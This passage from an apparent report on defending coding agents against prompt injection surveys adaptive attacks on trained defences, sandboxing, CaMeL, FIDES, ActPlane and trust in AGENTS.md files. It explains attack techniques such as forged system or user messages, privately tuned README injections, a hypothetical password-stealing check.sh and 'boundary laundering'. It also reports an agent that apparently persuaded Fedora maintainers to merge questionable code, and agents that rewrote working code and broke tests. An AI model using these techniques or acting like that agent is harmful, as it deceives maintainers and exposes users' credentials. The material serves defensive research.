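Low attack success rates usually come from static tests, which run the same set of attacks against each new defence. A real attacker can study the defence and look for a way around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks designed to get around each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Nasr later worked on IH-Challenge.

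Nasr and colleagues ran their automated attacks in a loop. A program generated candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best ones to produce the next round. One version used reinforcement learning to train an LLM to write better attacks. Another used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful candidates and has an LLM alter them. A third used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's output, but the researchers found this version unreliable. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed, and they did not tightly limit computing power.

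Meta SecAlign had an attack success rate of 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do office work, banking, travel booking and team messaging. The genetic search raised that rate to 96%. In a simpler test, where the attacker only had to make the model output a chosen phrase, Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried. Most of the successful attacks on the trained defences imitated system-level prompts, though the training was supposed to make models give that level of authority only to real ones.

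The other defences did little better. Two relied on prompting. One marked off passages by source, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three of four separate detectors let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The defences were tested on different tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The search succeeded in 69% of a subset of the scenarios, and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of that subset.

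Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image classifiers. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. Only training that searched for fresh attacks at every step gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it had searched for. The results for StruQ and Meta SecAlign therefore show the weakness of one way of training, but not that training must fail. IH-Challenge uses an attacker that changes during training, an approach the image research supports.

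Guo and colleagues also tested their own model against adaptive attackers. They used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5 that no longer refused requests to attack the finished GPT-5-Mini, whose weights were fixed. The attacks rarely worked at first, but their success rate rose as the attacker trained. An output monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each response against the hierarchy, slowed this increase.

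More recent models still have this problem. Edelman and colleagues reported that tool output forged to look like a user's message could direct every model they tested, including Claude Opus 5. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist text that sounds like a user, but it remained vulnerable to text that copies the chat format.

### The attacker's costs

Supporters of training can accept all this and still point out that the attacks became harder. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after the new training, and offered a shared bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. The attackers could revise their attempts after every failure.

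| Model tested by Guo and colleagues | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini after IH-Challenge training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| The same, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

People tried harder to break the trained model but succeeded less often. The tasks resembled those used in training, such as extracting a secret PIN, so the table does not show how well a coding agent would handle a hostile repository.

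How much protection such a reduction gives depends on how many tries the attacker has. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance falls to 55% at a rate of 0.4% and to 33% at 0.2%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some tasks are harder than others, but the calculation shows why lowering the success rate per attempt matters most when attempts are few. An attacker who has to plant text in a well-run project and wait may get only one or two tries before a maintainer notices.

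*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives further evidence that attacking a stronger model takes more effort. The study used 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals in AgentDojo. In the most successful method, one LLM wrote injections, a second scored the agent's reactions, and the first revised the promising injections. This method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, but only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Counting success in any of four independent attempts raised the GPT-5 figure to 30%. These rates aren't comparable with the 96% against Meta SecAlign, because the attack method, the choice of tasks and the models all differed.

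Hofer and colleagues also found that injections developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker had to query GPT-5 itself rather than prepare the attack on a downloaded model. Some safety-trained LLMs refused to write the injections, but this is a small obstacle while other models will write them. However, a single injection tuned on several tasks often worked on other tasks, so the attacker need not know what the user will ask for.

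For coding agents, the need to query the target does little to stop an attacker. Anyone with an account can run a commercial agent on a private copy of a repository, revise the README until the attack works, and publish only the final version. The vendor might notice the repeated attempts, but the victim would see only the published version. If the project is popular, agents will also read that text many times. If an injection worked 0.2% of the time, 10,000 readings would produce about 20 successes.

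## The view that the boundary must be enforced outside the model

An attacker with enough tries will sometimes mislead even a well-trained model. Some security engineers therefore assume that the model will fail and use ordinary software to limit the consequences. A database server rejects a request from a program that lacks the right permissions, however the request is worded, and the software around a model can block a tool call in the same way. On this view, developers can make an agent safe without first training its model to tell documentation from privileged instructions.

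Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of a deployment into two parts, how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. As a rough formula,

expected harm = probability of a failure × damage per failure.

According to Anthropic, better training has made damage less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain access to more systems. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would not have done a year earlier. Containment reduces the possible damage because even a successful injection cannot leak a password the agent never had.

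### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions it needs for its job. An agent that answers questions about a codebase needs to read files, but not to change them or send email. A sandbox enforces such limits on the commands an agent runs. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's list of its own measures, which include process sandboxes, virtual machines, limits on file access, and controls on outgoing network traffic. If credentials never enter the sandbox, they cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

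Suppose the hostile copy of scripts/check.sh collects passwords and sends them to a stranger. In a sandbox with no credentials and no outgoing connections, it finds nothing and can't send anything. The harmless copy runs its tests normally in the same sandbox. The calculation about two identical repositories assumed that running the script was right in one and wrong in the other. A sandbox can make running the script tolerable in both, so nothing has to tell them apart.

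Sandboxing works only for damage that the sandbox can contain. A coding agent needs to be able to edit the project, and any script it runs can edit it too. A hostile script could add a back door to the code, which would leave the sandbox when the user merged the change. Many setup steps also have to download packages, and stolen data could leave through any address the operator opens for downloads. An ordinary sandbox applies the same limits on files and connections no matter whose text the agent is following.

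### A model that reads but cannot act

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them by storing it in variables, and it shows the privileged model only the variables' names.

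*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of meeting notes sent to a colleague. The privileged model requests the notes, and the software stores them under a name such as NOTES. The privileged model then requests a summary of NOTES, which the quarantined model writes and the software stores as SUMMARY. The privileged model then instructs the software to send SUMMARY to the colleague. An instruction hidden in the notes could spoil the summary, but the only model that reads the notes cannot send email.

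An attacker can still tamper with the values that pass through a legitimate sequence of steps. If the agent also took the colleague's address from the notes, the attacker could replace it with their own and receive the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this a data-flow attack because it changes the data but not the agent's choice of tools.

### Fixing the plan before reading

An agent can commit to a series of tool calls while its context contains only trusted text, instead of choosing each call after seeing the result of the previous one.

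Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the term "control-flow integrity" from systems security. A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that specifies which tools run and in what order for any results the tools may return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it never departs from a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools.

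A plan can contain branches, such as "if the tests pass, open a pull request; otherwise, report the failures." Untrusted text can influence which branch the agent takes, for instance by making failed tests look successful, but it can't add a third branch that emails the source code to someone.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines a fixed plan with a quarantined model and adds checks on the data. Willison, who welcomed it partly because it addresses a flaw in his own pattern, illustrates it with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". The planner, a privileged LLM, sees the request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program in a language like Python. In simplified form, it might be:

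```
notes = read_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
document = find_document(title)
send_email(to="Bob", attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may read it, and carries those labels over to anything computed from the value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy.

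Someone who altered the meeting notes could make the quarantined model return the title of a confidential salary list, and the program would then fetch the wrong document. A policy that lets people receive only files they may read would stop the email unless Bob was allowed to read the list, in which case the email would go out with the wrong attachment.

### The check.sh sentence under CaMeL

A user might ask a CaMeL agent to correct the spelling of "recieve" in the README and open a pull request. The planner has not read the README, and it could write:

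```
text = read_file("README.md")
write_file("README.md", text.replace("recieve", "receive"))
open_pull_request("Fix a spelling mistake")
```

The README's sentence about check.sh passes through the program as part of the value called text, and no line of the program runs a command, so the script never runs in either the hostile repository or the harmless one. In the harmless one, the agent therefore skips a check that the maintainers wanted. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the miss rate is 0 and the false-alarm rate is 1.

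The user can avoid the false alarm by asking for the check directly. The planner then adds a line that runs scripts/check.sh, and that line has the user's authority. But control-flow integrity covers only the agent's tool calls, not what a program does once a call has started it. If an attacker controls the repository, the agent will follow its plan exactly and still run the attacker's script, so it also needs a sandbox.

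The difficulty is greater when the user says, "Follow the README's instructions for contributors, then open a pull request." The planner doesn't know what those instructions are, so it has to leave a gap for them:

```
text = read_file("README.md")
command = ask_quarantined("What must contributors run first?", text)
run_command(command)
open_pull_request("Fix a spelling mistake")
```

The sequence of tool calls is still fixed, but a shell command is itself a small program, and the person who wrote the README now chooses it. The interpreter tracks that the command came from an untrusted file. A policy that allows such commands lets the user's task succeed in a harmless repository but also lets the attack succeed in a hostile one, and a policy that forbids them blocks both.

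The operator could instead declare the README trusted and show it to the planner. CaMeL's guarantee would then protect the agent from every other file but not from the README. A narrower solution would let the quarantined model choose from a list of commands that the planner wrote beforehand, such as pytest or make test. This suits projects that use standard commands, but most such lists would omit scripts/check.sh, and its name doesn't indicate what the script contains. The agent could also ask the user to approve the command, but the user would then have to decide whether to trust it.

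### What CaMeL costs and prevents

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others, a setup coding agents also use. They divided the tools in AgentDojo among specialised agents and ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an injected goal on each of five models. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded.

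All the attacks that got past CaMeL had the same cause. One agent's program pasted text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, into a message to a second agent. The second agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and added the attacker's step to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Something similar happens when a CLAUDE.md file imports a README. No attack succeeded after the researchers sent instructions and untrusted values separately and had the interpreter reject any instruction that depended on a tool's output.

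The agents in these tests had no policies on data, so the results show the effect of the fixed plans alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge a fault that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter. The interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted when that value depends on an untrusted condition, so the guarantee depends on how well the software tracks the labels.

CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial asset management, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Some tasks needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result, and the plan did not include it. Coding agents constantly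 face this situation, since an error message often determines which file to open next.

CaMeL may also lose much of its protection when added to an existing agent. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, tested a simplified version that derived a policy from the user's request and used it to block shell commands. This version did not measurably reduce the attack success rate. An adaptation of Progent, another system for restricting an agent's privileges, did not either, and it cut task completion by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. Of the defences added in that experiment, only Meta SecAlign, a trained model, gave a measurable improvement. These results apply to the adaptations, not the full systems. The simplified version kept CaMeL's policy but not its interpreter or quarantined model, so its failure suggests that a policy on commands is a poor substitute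 for keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control relaxes the fixed plan by letting the agent decide its next step after each result, while software tracks which data has influenced the agent. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built one such system, FIDES, at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

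FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. In the simplest version, integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and anything that combines the two is untrusted:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

The symbol ⊔, pronounced "join", gives the label of the combination. For confidentiality, a label can list the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text that draws on both:

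{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

An integrity label can similarly list everyone who might have written the data, and joining two such labels combines their lists. A README's label would then include its possible authors, which a role label such as "tool" does not. Costa and colleagues' experiments used only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted.

With these labels, a policy can allow a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. But a single untrusted file would then taint the whole context and block every such call for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by hiding the file in a variable, as in the dual-model pattern, but only when the file's label is more restrictive than the context's. The planner can have a quarantined model answer questions about the hidden text, and the answers stay hidden too. The planner can also read the text directly,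 but the file's restrictions then apply to the context.

Very short answers can be an exception. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from k options carries at most log₂ k bits (2 bits for four options). An attacker cannot fit an instruction into one bit, so a policy might let the planner see whether an email contains a meeting request and act on the answer. The answer may still be false, and the user would then get an unwanted meeting.

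Costa and colleagues tested their planners with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The basic planner in the table reads everything and chooses its next step freely. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the last shows the number of successful injections in a separate set of runs.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
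|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The unweighted average across the four settings is 84% for the undefended planner, 42% for the same planner with policy checks and 50% for FIDES. Hiding untrusted data therefore recovered some of the usefulness lost to the checks, but most of the loss remained.

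The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A real operator could not know those fields in advance. They also reviewed the injections by hand and excluded those that had only altered text or had caused an action the policies allowed. Before this review, AgentDojo's automatic grading had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks. The experiment shows that the software enforced its policies when the labels covered every attack.

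### The objection about lost usefulness

Critics can argue from these figures that few people will use an agent that fails at half its tasks. Defenders of external enforcement reply that much of the loss comes from weak models. FIDES requires its planner to track variables, and GPT-4o often confused their names or made calls that needlessly tainted the context. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model, the completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. CaMeL's losses were also smaller with stronger models.

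However, better models cannot recover every failed task, because the policy was meant to block most of the ones that Costa and colleagues examined. Many banking tasks, for example, involve reading a file and following its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment that the file requests. "Follow the README" has the same problem. The policy would still block a more capable planner unless someone changed the label or the policy.

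How much this limit matters depends on what people use agents for. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 43.8% of its banking tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right steps depend on what the agent finds. Software work usually depends on what the agent finds in the repository, so the losses for a coding agent could be closer to those in banking.

### Turning written rules into checks

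Someone also has to write the policies. Many projects already have rules in their instruction files, and two systems from 2026 use LLMs to turn those rules into software checks. Both systems are mainly designed for agents that forget or ignore legitimate rules, though the checks can also stop some harmful actions.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md into checks. A line such as "Use pytest" may apply only to the tests of one part of a project, so the system keeps the headings above each line, and an LLM uses them to rewrite the line as a rule that makes sense alone. An LLM then sorts the rules by kind, and a coding agent writes a Python check for each rule that a program can test. For rules about commands, ContextCov puts a small wrapper where the shell will find it before the real program. If a project forbids "npm run compile", the wrapper blocks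 that command and returns a message that quotes the rule. Other checks examine the code's syntax or the dependencies between its parts. Rules that require judgement go to an LLM, which can only issue warnings.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from twelve Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The agent's final changes broke none of the checked rules in 88.3% of tasks, compared with 67.0% when it only had AGENTS.md in its context. It also fixed more of the bugs, 57.3% compared with 53.0%. The median time per task rose from 185 to 240 seconds. The compliance figures are biased in ContextCov's favor because the checks that guided the agent were also used to grade it. A separate LLM critic rated the two sets of changes almost equally compliant, at 30.1% and 29.2%.

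### ActPlane and its study of 64 repositories

If an agent writes a script in one step and runs it in the next, a check on the second tool call has access only to the script's name. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file a program opens and every connection it makes.

The researchers first examined what projects' written rules require. On 23 May 2026 they collected 84 instruction files from 64 popular public repositories and used LLM agents to divide them into 2,116 statements. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 64% were policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an agent's actions. The rest were descriptions.

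| What enforcing the policy involves | Example | Share of 1,361 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Judging reasoning or style of communication | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." | 17% |
| Inspecting the contents of files | "Prefer const over let." | 38% |
| Watching for a single action | "Never push to main directly." | 29% |
| Remembering earlier actions | "Run the full test suite before committing." | 16% |

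The operating system can enforce the last two kinds, which make up 607 of the 1,361 policies, or 45%. Policies that depend on earlier actions were the least common kind, but 81% of the repositories had at least one. The check.sh sentence is also this kind of policy, because a program that enforces it has to remember whether the script has run.

Few policies were complete enough to enforce as written. Of the 1,127 that software could check in some way, only 26.4% named all the commands and files involved. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as a rule against updating dependencies without approval. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of general rules would cover only a small part of what projects want, and that the agent is well placed to fill in the details because it has already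 read the repository.

In ActPlane, an agent translates each policy into a short formal rule, which the kernel enforces. For example, one rule blocks a Git commit unless the project's tests have passed since the last code change. When a rule blocks an action, ActPlane sends the agent the reason and what to do instead.

ActPlane also applies information-flow control to whole programs. Suppose a rule forbids sending data from .env, a file that often holds passwords, over the network. Any process that reads .env receives a label, which passes to the processes it starts and the files it writes. If the hostile check.sh read the passwords and handed them to a second program to send, the kernel would still block the connection. CaMeL and FIDES track data between tool calls, so they would not detect what happened inside the script.

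Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other systems on 190 recorded sequences of agent actions, some of which broke a rule. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of the sequences, against 48.9% for tool-level tracking based on FIDES. The gap came mainly from violations inside scripts and other files, where checks on tool calls caught few or none. When ActPlane explained a violation it had detected, the agent corrected itself 97.7% of the time, compared with 31.4% when ActPlane gave only a refusal.

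### The cost of writing policies

LLMs have made writing policies much cheaper. A common objection to this approach is that writing them by hand is slow, but a Codex agent translated all 607 enforceable policies into rules in 34 minutes, at $0.028 each. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a software engineer would cost about $11 per rule. In their tests, the kernel checks increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%.

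Correcting bad rules takes more work than these figures suggest. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sequences in the comparison that broke no rule, nearly always because the translated rule was too broad. Human reviewers agreed with 82.8% of 384 violations that ContextCov had reported in existing code. Sharma accepts some false alarms on principle. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival package managers throughout the project, and developers are then supposed to make the instruction more precise.

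In a test of 361 tasks designed to lead agents into unsafe actions, ActPlane, using rules generated from the task descriptions, stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were already safe without it. Some harmful actions, such as sending a damaging chat message, had no effect that the kernel could observe.

### Which text becomes a rule

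A system that enforces written rules has to start from the right text. ContextCov tries to enforce every constraint it finds in an instruction file. Sharma assumes that authorised maintainers wrote the file and that the repository is not hostile, so ContextCov doesn't have to decide whether the file has authority. In the experiment, most of the projects' original material predated coding agents, so an LLM wrote an AGENTS.md file for each project from sources such as contributor guides and configuration files. This turned advice for human contributors into rules that software enforced.

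In ActPlane, a rule loaded before the agent starts, whether written by a person or another agent, has higher authority than any rule the working agent adds later. The working agent cannot remove or weaken the earlier rules, so an attacker who takes control of it can remove only the restrictions it placed on itself. In the test on unsafe tasks, the rule-writing agent saw only the task description, so no untrusted file could influence the rules.

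Setting a rule before the agent starts protects it from later interference, but doesn't show that the rule was legitimate. Suppose an operator let ActPlane translate the hostile repository's AGENTS.md before the agent started, and the file contained the check.sh sentence. The kernel could then stop the agent from pushing its changes until the attacker's script had run successfully. A separate rule about .env might limit the damage, but enforcement would have made the attacker's sentence harder for the agent to ignore. Sharma advises organisations to treat AGENTS.md as strictly as the files that control their automated builds, which means someone must review changes to it before an agent relies on them.

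## The view that people must decide whose documentation an agent obeys

Anyone who reviews AGENTS.md before an agent relies on it is deciding whose text the agent should follow. Some developers think coding agents mainly lack such decisions. Maintainers write documentation for contributors to follow, and a user who wants to contribute to a project usually wants the agent to follow it too. A strict separation between text and instructions would prevent that. On this view, the agent needs to be told whose directions its user is willing to take, and only the user or operator can decide that.

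Churchill (2026) argues in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* that trust in an instruction file should depend on who wrote it. A company can trust a file in a repository it controls, but it should treat one from a stranger's repository like a web page or an email, however official it looks.

Recording the user's decision also changes the earlier calculation about two repositories. The agent had to treat both copies of the check.sh sentence alike because its observations were the same. If the user has marked one project as trusted and the other as untrusted, the observations differ:

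(o, trusted) ≠ (o, untrusted),

where o is everything else the agent observes. It can now follow one copy and ignore the other. But if the user wrongly trusts both projects, the observations match again and the hostile script runs.

### Documentation that already serves as policy

Many projects already expect agents to follow ordinary documentation. OpenStack's *Agentic Coding*, a guide for contributors to the cloud-computing project Nova, states that every binding convention belongs in documentation written for people, where agents are expected to find it. Nova's short agent files point to that documentation. The GitLab page of ns-3, a network simulator, has a notice telling AI tools to read and follow the README, the contribution guide and the agent instruction files.

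A proposal for the Linux kernel would add an AGENTS.md file that only links to the README, which leads to the rules for coding assistants. According to Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents*, one agent tested without the file added a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch. Kernel rules reserve that line for people, who use it to certify their right to submit the code. With the file, both agents tested followed the rules. Some developers objected that reading so much documentation would use too many tokens.

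Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, measured how common written instructions for agents have become. The census, taken on 16 October 2026, covered 22,854 recently active GitHub repositories in thirteen programming languages, each with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Where both files existed, one usually just pointed to the other, so Zarzycki counted them as a single set of instructions.

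The median set contained 818 words, and 98.2% of sets contained at least one rule. In an average repository, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and the rest were references, such as commands and links. About half of the repositories had a rule about checking work before declaring it finished. Language models classified the statements, and Zarzycki checked only 60 by hand, agreeing with the models 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description. Nearly three-quarters of the rules gave no reason, so an agent often has no stated purpose to judge a rule by.

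Projects also have conflicting rules. Among repositories with rules on commit messages (the notes that accompany each saved change), 7.5% prohibited crediting an AI tool, while 59 repositories required it. Training can't teach a model which rule to follow, because that depends on which project will receive the change.

### Whether agents comply

A user's decision to trust a project's documentation has little effect if the agent never reads it. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SWE-CC from the developer documentation of twelve Python projects. They used an LLM to extract 1,759 obligations, kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check, and had the LLM write a checker for each. For example, one SymPy policy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so its checker counts the characters in that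 line.

Agents then worked on 500 bug-fixing tasks, each requiring a complete contribution with commits and a pull request. Dang and colleagues gave the agents the address of the documentation and told them to consult it before starting. The agents tried to fetch it in only 28.9% of runs and obtained policy text in 12.6%. The checkers examined both the agents' actions during the task and the finished work. The agents violated 43.1% of the policies that applied, although most of their patches fixed the bug.

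In a second set of runs, the policies were in a local file that the agents were told to read. They opened it in 91.6% of runs, and average compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points, to about 66%. Most of the remaining failures therefore happened after the agent had seen the rule. Compliance with rules on Git and commit messages rose to around 90%, but compliance with rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as a requirement to disclose the tool, reached only 26.6% with one harness and 30.7% with the other.

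These figures are estimates, since 64% of the checkers only approximate the rule they check, and human reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150. Stronger models than the four tested were also available by then. Still, the results show that agents can neglect legitimate documentation even when the user explicitly tells them to consult it.

### Rules that expose unreviewed contributions

Two Linux projects have used agents' obedience to deal with machine-written contributions that nobody has read. NetworkManager, which handles network connections, added a line to AGENTS.md requiring any bot to include the word "biblioklept" in its commit messages and other communication with the project. The word means "book thief" and rarely comes up in discussions of networking. Churchill reports that the project's automated checks scan submissions for it.

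systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, requires an agent that changes the source code to add a note at the top of the README: "Remove this line to confirm you've reviewed this PR before submitting." The contributor is supposed to delete the note by hand. If it is still there when the pull request arrives, nobody has reviewed the changes properly. Whittaker (2026), in *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements*, describes the safeguard as part of the final release of 22 September.

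The NetworkManager rule comes close to indirect prompt injection, since the agent follows an outsider's instruction even though the user may prefer to hide the agent's involvement. The rule is legitimate because maintainers are entitled to set conditions for contributions to their own project. This entitlement lets them require a particular word in a commit message, but it doesn't extend to a contributor's passwords. People therefore have to decide both whose documentation an agent obeys and what that documentation can require.

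Churchill argues that an agent has no good way around these rules, because it must either mark its contribution or break the project's policy. But a maintainer who sees no mark can't tell whether a person wrote the contribution, an agent ignored the rule, or someone removed the mark. If agents followed such rules at the 30.7% rate in SWE-CC, most machine-written submissions would lack the mark. The rate may well be higher for a file that the harness loads automatically. Sjors (2025), who proposed a disclosure rule for Bitcoin Core's AGENTS.md in *doc: add AGENTS.md*, reported that the agent in one code editor usually followed such a rule, but that anyone who wanted to hide the tool could edit the message.

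### When the instruction file is out of date

Even a file from the right people can contain the wrong instruction. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention while all the existing code used another. In one, the file required print for status messages, but the code used Python's logging system. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project. Each feature required choosing between the two conventions four or five times, and the feature requests didn't mention conventions.

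The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user-level instruction file, which applies to all of a user's projects. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency.

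| Result reported by Xu and Wu | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 89.4% | 100% |

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, because the instruction file arrives in a user message and the code as tool output. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, because they never delivered the same file as tool output for comparison. The effect of the sentence stating which source should prevail is clearer, because it reversed most of the agents' choices while the file and its label stayed the same.

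The sentence suited these projects because the file was always the outdated source. Suppose a team decides to replace print with logging and updates AGENTS.md first. An agent given the sentence would probably keep writing print until someone converted the old code. Xu and Wu suggest separating rules from descriptions instead. The agent would follow a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" and could check a description such as "we use print for progress messages" against the code.

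### Ways to grant authority

Developers and users already have some ways to record a decision about trust, and could add others to a harness. Each certifies something different.

| Mechanism | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Folder-trust dialog | A user agreed to let the agent work with this folder |
| Approval of a single action | A user allowed the action as the prompt displayed it |
| Precedence rule | Nothing about the author; it settles which of two conflicting texts prevails |
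| Code-owner review | A designated person accepted a particular change |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this content |
| Recorded provenance | A person or program recorded this account of the text's origin |

#### Trusting a folder

Claude Code and some code editors ask users whether they trust a folder before working in it. This is a sensible time to ask, since the user may know where the project came from. But the answer applies to everything in the folder, including third-party packages copied into it, and it usually still applies after the files change.

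Even a single file may have several sources. In Zarzycki's census, 33.1% of the instruction sets with a file history contained text associated with a generator, a tool or another project, or began with a change marked as AI-assisted. Development frameworks had inserted their own text into 93 sets. Users also download ready-made instruction files from strangers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* that detectors could not reliably identify maliciously altered ones.

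One reply is to narrow the grant. A harness could ask about each instruction file separately and store a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. If the file changed, the hash would no longer match and the harness could ask again, ideally showing only the changed lines. This would catch a malicious update but also interrupt the user for harmless ones. Zarzycki counted 106,279 commits that touched these files, or about 18 for each instruction set.

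#### Approving single actions

A harness can also ask the user to approve each command before it runs. If the agent tries to run scripts/check.sh, the user sees the command and can refuse. But the command looks the same in the hostile repository and the harmless one, so approval offers little protection unless the user also reads the script.

The best-known objection is approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading. Checking 200 tool calls for 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes, which could easily cancel the time the agent saves. Defenders reply that most actions need no approval if a sandbox limits their effects. The harness can then prompt the user only for actions that reach outside the sandbox, such as sending data to a new address. Checking five such requests for 15 seconds each would take 75 seconds. The user still has to recognise a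 bad request, but has a reason to look at it.

#### Setting precedence among files

When AGENTS.md files conflict, the nearest one takes precedence, so a team can set different conventions for different parts of a project. This rule also helps an attacker whose contribution includes a new AGENTS.md file in a subfolder, because that file overrides the top-level one for any work done there.

Operators can reduce this danger by settling certain subjects in a file that outsiders can't edit, as Xu and Wu did for conflicts between documentation and code. But nobody has shown that their sentence would work against a project file written to defeat it. A precedence rule also helps only when two texts conflict, and the advice to run check.sh may not conflict with anything.

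#### Review by code owners

On GitHub, a project can list the people responsible for particular files and require their approval before anyone merges a change to them. If AGENTS.md and the README are on the list, a stranger can't change either without approval from one of those people. This protects agents that use the project later, if the person approving the change understands what the new text will make an agent do.

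Reviewers can fail at this. Tux Machines' *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reports that an apparently rogue agent persuaded maintainers of Fedora, a Linux distribution, to merge questionable code into its installer. The agent also submitted changes to several other projects, and some accepted them.

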